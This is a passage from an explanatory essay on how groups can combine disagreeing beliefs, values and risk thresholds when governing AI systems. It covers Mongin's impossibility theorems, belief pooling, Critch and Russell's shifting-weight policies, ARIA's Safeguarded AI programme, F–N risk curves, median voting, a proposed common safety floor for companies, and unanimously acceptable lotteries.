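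With three or more people, the full result needs stronger conditions. Everyone's utilities must be independent, which means that for each person there are two prospects between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. Their probabilities must also be independent, in a similar algebraic sense. If only the utilities are independent, the group still copies one person's probabilities, and if only the probabilities are, it copies one person's utilities. Mongin notes that other compromises may exist when these conditions fail. With only three outcomes, for instance, at most two people can have independent utilities, so the theorem is less restrictive for large groups judging few outcomes.

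Another possible way to avoid the impossibility is to let the value of an outcome depend on the state, since money may matter less to someone who is ill. Mongin shows that this works, but that a person's preferences then no longer reveal their probabilities. When he adds enough structure to recover the probabilities, dictatorship can return for some groups of states.

A group could also give up ranking every pair of options and use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the virologist considers any chance of misuse from 1 to 5 per cent plausible, and the analyst any chance from 4 to 30 per cent. A 2016 theorem by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon shows that the group can respect both people's preferences if it uses only probabilities in the overlap, from 4 to 5 per cent. If the ranges don't overlap, it has to ignore someone's preferences. Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible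 to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) lets people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. The group can then respect everyone's preferences only if the values each person finds most plausible overlap. If the virologist's best guess is 3 per cent and the analyst's is 4, someone's preferences again get zero weight, however similar their views are otherwise.

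### Agreement for opposite reasons

These theorems count against collective rationality only if a group ought to follow every unanimous preference, and a bet shows why it might not have to. Two parties bet 1 unit against each other on an event, and each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 units, so both want the bet. But the winner gains what the loser loses, so their combined gain is zero whatever happens. Their expected gains add up to 1.6 units only because their probabilities contradict each other.

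People can agree on a preference without agreeing on the reasons for it, which Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls *spurious unanimity*. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5, and each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer the duel, but they would not fight if their beliefs were similar. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side, so everyone backs a two-thirds voting rule. A body choosing its own threshold for approving AI systems could reach agreement in the same way.

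Mongin argues that a collective decision needs reasons, and that under the Pareto principle these can only come from the individuals. When the individuals' reasons conflict, the group has no reason of its own for the preference they share. This doesn't show that the shared preference is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues similarly claim only that society shouldn't justify the duel by citing the gentlemen's agreement, not that it should forbid the duel.

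The principle that adults should be free to bet is a good defence of letting two people wager their own money, but it is weaker when the stake is a system that millions of others will use, because those people have not agreed to the bet.

### Respecting unanimity only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues therefore limit unanimity to options for which all individuals assign the same probabilities to the possible outcomes. They call these options lotteries. Their *restricted Pareto condition* requires that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. The condition does not cover the bet, the duel, or the panel's preference for the full answer.

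They prove that the condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with belief weights that add up to 1. The result about probabilities is surprising, because the condition includes no rule for combining beliefs. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a 50 per cent chance. One option gives x if the event happens and y otherwise, and a second swaps x and y. Everyone is indifferent between the two options, whatever they think of x and y. Society must therefore be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a 50 per cent chance. The rest of the proof extends this to every other combination of individual probabilities, assuming that people can divide events as finely as they like.

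The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on values. A panel can give an experienced forecaster more say about the chance of misuse without giving that person more say about how bad misuse would be. In the example, with the harms weighted equally, the panel switches back to the full answer if the virologist's probability gets more than about 92 per cent of the weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it allows one person to have all the weight unless the group adopts further conditions.

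Later work sets different conditions for accepting a unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept one if at least one shared belief could justify it for everyone. Bets still fail this test because no single probability makes both sides worthwhile, but the panel passes because both members would favour the full answer at a 1 per cent chance of misuse. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* instead tests unanimity against the beliefs that society could consider reasonable. If these include the analyst's 30 per cent, the panel's agreement doesn't count, because the virologist would expect 18 units of harm at that probability. The second test is more prudent for a safety decision, since optimists can't pass it by citing one convenient estimate.

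Society can also keep a set of probabilities and use it to make cautious choices. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) derives a set containing only weighted averages of the individuals' beliefs, so the group is never more uncertain than its members' disagreement warrants. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) starts from choices on which people have the same tastes and gives a condition under which society's set must include every combination of individual beliefs.

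### Pooling probabilities

The theorem of Gilboa and colleagues leads to *linear pooling*, a weighted average of people's probabilities. The main alternative, *geometric pooling*, raises each person's probabilities to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results across people, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The two methods respond differently to new evidence.

Suppose one panellist gives a 10 per cent chance that a system has a hidden flaw, and another gives 50 per cent. The system then fails a test, and they agree that failure is four times as likely if the flaw exists. Averaging their estimates before updating gives 30 per cent, which the test result raises to 63. If the panellists update separately, to 31 and 80 per cent, their average is 55. With geometric pooling and equal weights, the result is 57 per cent in either order. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian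 Aggregation*, proves that, given continuity and a minimal respect for unanimity, a group can both maximise expected utility and update correctly only if it combines values linearly and beliefs geometrically. A group that combines both linearly is rational at any one moment but not over time.

Geometric pooling also handles some private information better than linear pooling. Suppose a fault has one of three causes, A, B or C. One team has ruled out A and another has ruled out B, so each gives C a 50 per cent chance. Linear pooling leaves C at 50 per cent, although together the teams know that C is the cause. Geometric pooling gives C 100 per cent, because one team's zero eliminates A and the other's eliminates B. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a similar case with racehorses. It shows that unanimity can mislead even where everyone's probabilities agree, a problem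 that Mongin and Marcus Pivato named *complementary ignorance*. But if one panellist wrongly gives a catastrophe zero probability, geometric pooling makes the whole panel's probability zero too.

Neither method can recover evidence that the panellists have not disclosed. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. One per cent of the balls are white. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person would have to have drawn white too. If both report 1 per cent, any average of their reports is also 1 per cent. But an observer who understands the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the total is certainly even.

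Safety teams could make the same mistake in a milder form. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, point out that people fail to see how two weak signals of a rare event add up to strong evidence. Suppose a dangerous flaw has a prior probability of 1 per cent, and two teams each find an independent warning sign that is ten times as likely if the flaw exists. Each team reports about 9 per cent, so either kind of average is also about 9 per cent. Given both signs, the correct probability is about 50 per cent. The teams should therefore share their evidence before anyone averages their probabilities.

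Even a well-informed panel may all overlook the same thing. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) notes that a decision maker who doubts the experts' overall competence may reasonably be more pessimistic than any of them. Following the experts' unanimous view makes more sense when they know the subject well or represent a wide range of opinion.

### Shifting weight towards the better predictor

Another option is to accept the bets. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider several parties, such as companies or states, who build one AI system to observe and act over time on behalf of them all. The system's policy is Pareto-optimal if, with each party judging by its own beliefs, no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another.

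In their cake example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If a robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't reproduce it.

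Here is how the weights have to move in general. Write Uⱼ for party j's utility and Eⱼ for expectations under its beliefs.

1. The parties can choose between policies at random, so the combinations of expected utility within their reach form a convex region. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some non-negative weights.
2. Each expectation is an average over possible histories of observations, h. Party j's is the sum of Pⱼ(h) × Eⱼ[Uⱼ | h], where Pⱼ(h) is the probability it gave to those observations, given the system's actions.
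3. The system sees h before it acts. Its best action therefore maximises w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h].

Each party's effective weight is thus its original weight times the probability it gave to what happened, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two parties have equal weights, and one gave an incident-free month a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.3. If the month passes without an incident, the products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. After a second such month with the same predictions, they are 0.9 and 0.1. An incident in the first month would have changed them to 0.125 and 0.875. In Harsanyi's case, the parties share the same beliefs, so the weights never change.

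The calculation has the same form as Bayes's rule, but it changes the parties' influence as well as the predictions behind the system's actions. The party that expected incidents loses influence over every later decision, including decisions about privacy or fairness that are unrelated to its forecast. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, admits that this is somewhat counterintuitive, but shows that for any other arrangement there is a deal that both parties would have preferred. The policy avoids Mongin's theorem because it evaluates each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, rather than applying a single set of probabilities to everyone's utilities.

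### Would the parties keep to the agreement?

Both parties have reason to sign at the outset. In the example, each expects to predict better than the other, so each expects its own weight to average about 0.69 after the first month. The two figures add up to more than 1, as in the bet, so at least one party is too optimistic.

After two quiet months, the party with a weight of 0.1 may attribute the result to luck or insist that its values matter as much as before. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the benefits depend on the parties' willingness to uphold the contract once its implicit bets are settled. States that can withdraw or build their own systems may not be willing. A minimum weight for each party would make the agreement easier to keep, but both parties would give up some of the gains they expected when they signed.

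The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should want to see it before betting against him. The theorem doesn't set the starting weights either. As Critch points out, a policy that serves only one party is also Pareto-optimal, so the parties still have to bargain, and each may gain by misreporting its beliefs.

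Rare catastrophes cause a further difficulty. Suppose one party gives each month a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other gives it 1 per cent. Starting from equal weights, a year without a catastrophe raises the first party's weight only to 0.53. A catastrophe would then raise the second party's weight to about 0.9, but only after the harm was done. The system learns whom to trust from frequent, minor events, and success at predicting those may be weak evidence of good judgement about the worst risks.

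### Pool beliefs first, or combine preferences directly?

The case for pooling beliefs before combining them with values depends on a difference between the two. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin argues that people can claim authority over their own values but not over facts, which others can check against evidence. He therefore leans towards what economists call the *ex post* approach, in which one respects unanimity about how good the outcomes are, forms a probability separately, and then combines the two.

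Beliefs and values are hard to separate cleanly. Mongin points out that people consider a hole in the ozone layer bad because of what they believe about its effects. The virologist's 60 units and the analyst's 2 may likewise reflect different estimates of how many people would fall ill, as well as different attitudes to illness. A panel can partly separate the two by asking about casualties, costs and probabilities before it asks how much each outcome matters. The approach also requires far more information than a vote, and it doesn't determine whose probabilities to trust.

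Pooling beliefs first is usually easier to defend when the decision is whether to release a system to the public. Most of the people who bear the risk are not on the panel, evidence can correct some of the disagreement, and the developer can ask the panellists for their reasons. Combining preferences directly is more defensible when a few parties share control of a system, bear most of the consequences themselves, know each other's views and can enforce their agreement. Critch and Russell have in mind rival nations that might otherwise race to build separate systems. For such nations, a contract that settles some bets may be safer than no contract, although people elsewhere would still bear part of the risk.

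A panel can also check the two methods against each other. When pooling rejects an option that every member wants, as it does in the biology example, the chair can show the virologist and the analyst each other's estimates before anyone decides. If the analyst's evidence persuades the virologist that misuse is more likely than she thought, they will no longer agree. If she instead persuades him that the chance is 1 per cent, the average expected harm falls to 0.31 units and both methods favour the full answer.

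## Setting safety thresholds that stakeholders dispute

A panel that has agreed on the chance of misuse may still disagree about how large a chance is acceptable. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, ran into this problem in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to build a *gatekeeper*, a system that monitors other AI systems and keeps their behaviour safe. A gatekeeper contains a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a *safety specification*, a formal statement of which outcomes the system must avoid, and with what probability. It lets an AI system act only with a proof that the system's behaviour meets the specification in that model, but the proof can't show whether the specification covers the right outcomes or sets the right probabilities.

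In its 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months of work on the social side of the programme. It asked for, among other things, ways for the public to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk, and voting or bargaining methods that could handle irreconcilable differences in goals and risk tolerance. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the six teams it chose. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads one of them. Its project, Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems (ASPAI), uses social choice theory to elicit and combine stakeholders' views on risk thresholds and safety conditions. The team includes Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday, who co-organised the 2023 Berkeley workshop.

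The programme has since changed direction. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning because ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. His successor, Ammann, adds in a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that help AI agents produce formally verified software, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. It still lists combining preferences about acceptable risk as an open problem. The first round of social projects, including ASPAI, was due to start in March 2025 and run for 18 months, until around September 2026.

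### Risk curves

A single number is often too crude to express how much risk people will accept. Suppose 60 people in a country of 60 million die in separate accidents every year. Each person's annual risk is one in a million, the same as if there were a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes *individual risk*, a single person's annual probability of death, from *societal risk*, which concerns events that kill many people at once.

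Regulators in fields such as nuclear energy describe societal risk with an *F–N curve*. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the frequency of events that kill at least N people. A curve can describe the risk that experts estimate or the most that society will tolerate, and a system passes if its estimated curve lies below the tolerated one everywhere. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives a common form for the limit:

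F × N^α ≤ k

Here k sets the overall strictness and α, which is at least 1, sets how much stricter the limit becomes for larger accidents. With k at 10⁻³ and α at 1, accidents that kill at least 10 people may happen at most once in 10,000 years, and those that kill at least 1,000 at most once in a million years. With α at 2, the limits are once in 100,000 years and once in a billion years.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports existing limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths that range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. Under a Dutch rule, the accepted frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, as in the example with α at 2. These differences partly reflect three value judgements that Koessler and colleagues say any limit requires: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to deal with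 uncertainty. *The Alignment Trap* leaves benefits out. It assumes that society tolerates an ever smaller chance of catastrophe as AI becomes more capable, and concludes that the permitted alignment error must approach zero. People who expect large benefits from capable systems could reject that assumption.

The other curve, for actual risk, is also difficult to estimate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely each of many AI risks was to cause harm of different severities over five years, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. During the study, the researchers raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" harm to $100 billion but left the upper limit for "severe" harm at $10 billion. A curve drawn from the answers therefore has a gap between these amounts, where some panels might want to set their limit.

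### States to reach and states to avoid

Risk curves describe only harm. A *reach-avoid specification* also describes what the system is for, by naming a set of goal states as well as a set of forbidden ones. For an AI system that restores electricity after a blackout, it might require that, with probability at least p, power returns within an hour and no line overloads before then. Ammann's plan also discusses limiting how much the system may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, so that it isn't blamed for overloads that would have happened anyway.

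Stakeholders can disagree about the goal, forbidden states, deadline and required probability in a safety specification. Forbidding every state that any stakeholder objects to and requiring the strictest probability respects all the objections, but it may leave no system that qualifies. ARIA's call suggested merging the specifications into a function that scores each possible course of events. This always produces a ranking, but it can allow good results elsewhere to outweigh entering a forbidden state.

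Suppose a controller earns 1 point for restoring power and loses 100 for overloading a line. One controller restores power in 90 per cent of blackouts and never overloads a line, so it averages 0.90. Another restores power in 99 per cent but overloads a line in 0.05 per cent, so it averages 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94. The second scores higher even if the stakeholders had agreed to tolerate overloads in at most 0.01 per cent of blackouts. The safer controller scores higher only if the penalty is above 180 points. A developer who wants to keep the agreed limit should therefore reject any controller that exceeds it and use the score only to choose among the rest.

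### Voting on one limit

Now suppose five panellists have agreed on what counts as a failure and need to set the highest acceptable annual probability of one. Their preferred limits are 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The median is 10⁻⁴, while the mean is about 0.0022, or 22 times as high. Four of the five think the mean is too permissive. An extreme report can make it far worse:

| Reports | Median | Mean |
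|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0022 |
| The most permissive panellist reports 1 instead of 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.20 |
| The strictest panellist reports 0 instead of 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0022 |

The mean gives permissive panellists almost all the influence, because 10⁻⁶ and 0 are practically the same when averaged with 10⁻². Averaging the exponents shifts the influence to strict panellists. The honest reports give 10⁻⁴, but the strictest panellist can lower the result to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ by reporting 10⁻²⁰, or to 0 by reporting 0. The median is the same whether the panel works with probabilities or exponents.

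The median also gives panellists no reason to exaggerate, as long as their preferences are single-peaked along the scale of possible limits. The panellist who favours 10⁻³ would like a looser limit than the median of 10⁻⁴, but reporting 10⁻¹ wouldn't change the median because 10⁻³ is already above it. Reporting 10⁻⁵ would move the median to 10⁻⁵, which is worse for that panellist.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules have this property. He considered rules that use only people's favourite points, treat everyone equally and never choose a limit that everybody would want to move in the same direction. With n voters, the rules of this kind that never reward a false report are exactly those that add n − 1 fixed "phantom" votes to the real ones and take the median of them all. For the five panellists, the designer has four phantom votes to place:

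| Phantom votes | Limit | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 0, two at 1 | 10⁻⁴ | The ordinary median |
| Three at 0, one at 1 | 10⁻⁵ | Four of the five must tolerate a limit that high |
| Four at 0 | 10⁻⁶ | The strictest report decides |
| Four at 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | An existing limit of 10⁻⁵ stands unless all five want to move it the same way |

A panel can therefore be as cautious as it likes without encouraging exaggeration, but it has to choose the phantom votes before it sees the reports.

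Median voting also has weaknesses. It ignores how strongly people feel, so the two strictest panellists get a limit 10 or 100 times as high as they wanted, however bad they think a failure would be. Preferences may also not be single-peaked. Someone might prefer both a near-ban and wide access to a limit in between, because the middle limit would keep out researchers without stopping determined attackers. The panel also has to agree on units first, because a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per conversation still allows about 100 failures a day in a system that holds a million conversations daily.

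### Choosing the metrics as well

Someone has to decide what to measure before anyone can vote on a limit. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that stakeholders agree at the start of development on the metrics and limits a finished system must meet. They treat the choice of metrics as *multi-winner voting*, in which voters select a fixed number of candidates and some rules guarantee fair representation to groups. They suggest median-based procedures for setting the limits. They know of no work that guarantees fairness when metrics and limits are chosen together.

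Panels can't simply vote on which metrics to use and then vote on the limit for each. Suppose three of five panellists care about cyberattacks and two care about bias in screening job applications. A fair vote for two metrics selects one for each group. If all five then vote on the bias limit, the three who don't care about bias control the median, and they may choose a limit so loose that every system passes, in which case the minority gains nothing from having its metric selected. If only the two who care about bias set that limit, they could make it so strict that no system passes.

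The right limit for one metric can also depend on which other metrics the panel selects. A panellist might accept a harmful-reply rate of 10⁻³ if the developer must also show that it catches misuse quickly, but insist on 10⁻⁵ otherwise. That panellist has no single preferred limit to report until the list of metrics is final, and can't judge the list properly without knowing the limits.

Bachmann and colleagues add that stakeholders may have to make another collective decision after testing, because it can be unclear whether a system has met a limit. They also favour authorising each use of a general-purpose system separately, since people's requirements vary between uses.

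### A common floor for AI companies

Companies mostly set their own limits, and few of them state how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 8 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, because it only named dangerous capabilities and left the acceptable level of risk implicit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, and that companies should consult the public in the meantime. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The MPs say such decisions must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

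Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies explicitly define acceptable risk and use that definition to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. Companies would then rely mainly on those capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide releases directly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) applies this approach across companies. It proposes a common minimum that every company must meet, with a shared way of measuring it, and leaves each company free to be stricter.

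For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they estimate expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and scale the result by how widely the model is available. For automated AI research, which has no single path to harm, they look for models that break the existing trend in the rate of AI progress.

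Their cyber floor would require enhanced safeguards for any model that could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a fixed computing budget. In the results they cite from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI introduced extra safeguards because of its own threshold, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. A common floor would have required enhanced safeguards for both models.

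To keep one lucky attempt from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success always meets this requirement. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 per cent would solve the problem, since that takes two successes in ten.

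The harm estimates are much less certain than the test results. The calculation gives about $68 billion of additional harm a year from public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, against a reference limit of $1 billion taken from California law. To stay within the limit, a company would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. Anterola and colleagues stress that many inputs are their own illustrative assumptions and that the estimate leaves out the benefits of AI for defenders. They find too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. They also point out that the legal figure refers to a single incident, whereas theirs adds up a year of mostly small crimes. A risk curve would show large single incidents separately from an accumulation of small ones.

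A median vote overrules both stricter and looser views, while a common floor overrules only the looser ones. Somebody still has to choose the floor's level, though. The proposal takes the level from existing company policies and the law, and offers no way to settle disputes about it. Auditors could already check parts of the cyber floor, but no body has the power to enforce it.

### When requirements are logically linked

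Many safety decisions combine several yes-or-no judgements, and majority voting on them can contradict itself. Suppose three experts agree that a company should deploy a system only if the tests are sound and the safeguards hold:

| | The tests are sound | The safeguards hold | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

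Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule, including majority voting, can always give a complete and consistent set of collective judgements on linked statements like these if it lets each expert hold any consistent set of judgements, treats all experts equally, and decides each statement in the same way from the votes on that statement alone.

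The contradiction is especially dangerous in formal verification. If a developer entered all the majority's judgements as assumptions, a proof checker could derive any conclusion from them, including that an unsafe system is safe.

The panel can avoid the problem by voting only on the two conditions and deducing the decision, which here leads to deployment, or by voting only on the decision, which does not. How well these methods work depends on how often experts make mistakes. Suppose each expert judges each condition correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If both conditions hold, voting on the conditions approves the system 80 per cent of the time, and voting on the decision approves it 70 per cent of the time. If the tests are sound but the safeguards fail, the two methods wrongly approve it about 9 and 7 per cent of the time, respectively. Voting on the conditions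 is better at recognising good systems and gives reasons that others can check, but it is slightly less cautious.

A panel can give reasons for its decision and still be cautious if it requires more than a simple majority for each condition. Suppose there are two conditions and more than three-quarters of the experts accept each one. Fewer than a quarter then reject each condition, so more than half must accept both. With ten conditions, each would need more than 95 per cent support to guarantee that a majority accepts all ten. Every clause of a long safety specification can therefore have majority support even though hardly anyone thinks that a system meets all of them.

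### A lottery that meets everyone's minimum

Stakeholders who can't agree on a common limit may still be able to find something that satisfies everyone's own minimum. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study this problem when the developer can choose a lottery over a fixed list of options. Goldberg is also a member of the ASPAI team. Each person i has a utility uᵢ for every option, between 0 and 1, and an *acceptability threshold* τᵢ. If the lottery gives option j a probability of xⱼ, the person accepts it when

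x₁uᵢ(1) + x₂uᵢ(2) + … + xₘuᵢ(m) ≥ τᵢ

This is a linear inequality, so its boundary is a straight line when there are three options and a flat surface when there are more. That person accepts every lottery on one side of the boundary, a region called a *half-space*. A lottery that everyone accepts must lie in every person's half-space.

Their example has three people and three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold | Accepts the lottery when |
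|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | x₁ ≥ x₃ |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₃ ≤ 0.3 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | x₃ ≥ 0.125 |

The last column simplifies each inequality using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. No single option is acceptable to all three people. But the lottery (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) gives them 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, so they all accept it.

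Multiplying one person's utilities and threshold by the same number doesn't change what that person accepts. The method therefore avoids the comparisons between people that maximin needs, and in the biology example it can use the groups' ratings without putting them on a common scale. If each group sets its threshold at 0.5 on its own scale, the earlier maximin lottery is acceptable because it gives every group 0.52. If each sets its threshold at 0.55, no lottery is acceptable to every group, and the developer needs better options.

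### Finding it with yes-or-no questions

The developer doesn't need to know the utilities or thresholds. Choo and colleagues assume only that the developer can show a person a lottery and ask whether they accept it. To learn one person's boundary, the developer first asks about each option alone. It then repeatedly halves the interval between a rejected option and an accepted one to find the mixture at which the answer changes. Person 2, for example, accepts only option 2 on its own. They accept a mixture of options 1 and 2 if option 2 has a probability of at least 62.5 per cent, and a mixture of options 2 and 3 if option 2 has at least 40 per cent. Person 2's boundary is the line through the mixtures at exactly these probabilities.

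This gives an exact answer if all utilities and thresholds are multiples of some step ε. With steps of 0.1, seven halvings are enough for each mixture, so three options take at most 3 + 2 × 7 = 17 questions per person, or 51 for all three people. An adaptive algorithm can manage with fewer:

1. Propose a lottery that satisfies every boundary learned so far, giving option 1 as much probability as possible, then option 2, and so on.
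2. Ask the people whose boundaries are still unknown, one at a time. If they all accept, stop.
3. When someone rejects the lottery, learn that person's boundary and return to step 1. If no lottery satisfies all the known boundaries, report that none exists.

In the example, the algorithm first proposes option 1 alone. Person 1 accepts but person 2 rejects it, so the algorithm learns person 2's boundary and proposes (0.375, 0.625, 0). Person 3 rejects this, so the algorithm learns person 3's boundary and proposes about 0.30 for option 1, about 0.58 for option 2 and exactly 0.125 for option 3, which everyone accepts. This takes at most 39 questions and doesn't require learning person 1's boundary.

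The final proposal leaves persons 2 and 3 exactly at their thresholds, because the algorithm favours whichever option comes first on the list. The lottery (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) gives everyone a margin. Everyone accepts both, so the developer needs another way to choose between them, and should learn the remaining boundaries and apply a welfare objective or a vote to the lotteries that everyone accepts.

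With n people and m options, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to n² + nm log(1/ε). Choo and colleagues also give a randomised version that learns the boundaries of a small sample, proposes a lottery, and makes anyone who rejects it more likely to enter the next sample. It is always correct, and its expected number of questions is at most proportional to

nm log n + min(n, m³ log n) × m log(1/ε)

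For three options and 10,000 people, m³ log n is about 250, so ignoring constant factors, the algorithm would learn the boundaries of only a few per cent of people. Everyone still has to answer some questions. In the worst case, any method that is always correct needs at least on the order of (n − min(n, m)) + (min(n, m) − 1) log(1/ε) questions, which grows with the number of people. If the developer can predict who is most likely to object and asks them first, the adaptive algorithm may need to learn very few boundaries.

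When no acceptable lottery exists, the method can identify a group of at most m people whose requirements conflict. Suppose person 3 raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4. Option 3 then needs a probability of at least 0.25, and person 1 requires at least as much for option 1. But 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325, which exceeds person 2's limit of 0.3. The panel should then look for a new option or ask one of these people to compromise, instead of continuing to search for an acceptable lottery. Finding the lottery that the most people accept is much harder. Choo and colleagues show that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

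All these guarantees assume that people answer without error, but the kidney-allocation study discussed earlier gives reason to doubt this. If each of the 39 answers had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be less than 2 per cent, and a single mistake during the halving can put a boundary in the wrong place. People could also overstate their thresholds to get a better outcome. Before acting on the result, a developer should at least ask everyone again about the final lottery, or ask the conflicting group to confirm their requirements.

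### Does an average suit catastrophic risk?

Choo and colleagues suggest that a developer could send 90 per cent of traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10 per cent to a very robust one. A weighted average describes the safety of this mix well if harm grows in proportion to use, as it might for rude or mistaken replies, but not if one dangerous reply is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a weapon, and the riskier model gives each of them a usable answer with a probability of 1 per cent. If it handles all the traffic, at least one person almost certainly succeeds. If it handles only 10 per cent and a model that never helps handles the rest, the chance that someone succeeds is still 63 per cent, whereas a weighted average of the two models' risks would be only about 10 per cent. Stakeholders should therefore judge the risk of each mixture as a whole,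 and these judgements no longer form half-spaces.

The developer could instead make a single draw for everyone, as with the maximal lottery. The average is then a correct expected utility, but everyone has to live with the one option drawn. In the three-person example, each option is rejected by at least one person, so any draw leaves someone below their minimum. A person who agreed to a fair gamble may accept that, but one whose threshold represents a safety requirement probably would not, because the requirement applies to the system that actually runs.

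An average can also hide how large the worst outcome is. One death a year and a one-in-a-million annual chance of a million deaths have the same average, but the second is a million times worse under a risk curve with α at 2. The method can handle such curves with a single draw, because the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people is then the weighted average of the options' frequencies, so the limit at each N defines its own half-space. A developer could ask each person separately about accidents with at least 10, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, and treat each person's three answers as if they came from three people.

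An absolute prohibition is hard to express as a threshold on expected utility. In the biology example, the group of 35 rates the full answer at 0, guidance at 1 and refusal at 0.8. If their threshold is 0.8, a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of the full answer and an 80 per cent chance of guidance counts as acceptable to them. But some of them may reject any chance of a full answer while accepting both guidance and refusal. No threshold fits that view on these ratings, because any threshold low enough to permit refusal also permits some chance of the full answer. To respect their requirement, the developer would have to remove the full answer from the options before asking anyone about lotteries.

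## Deciding which options to rule out

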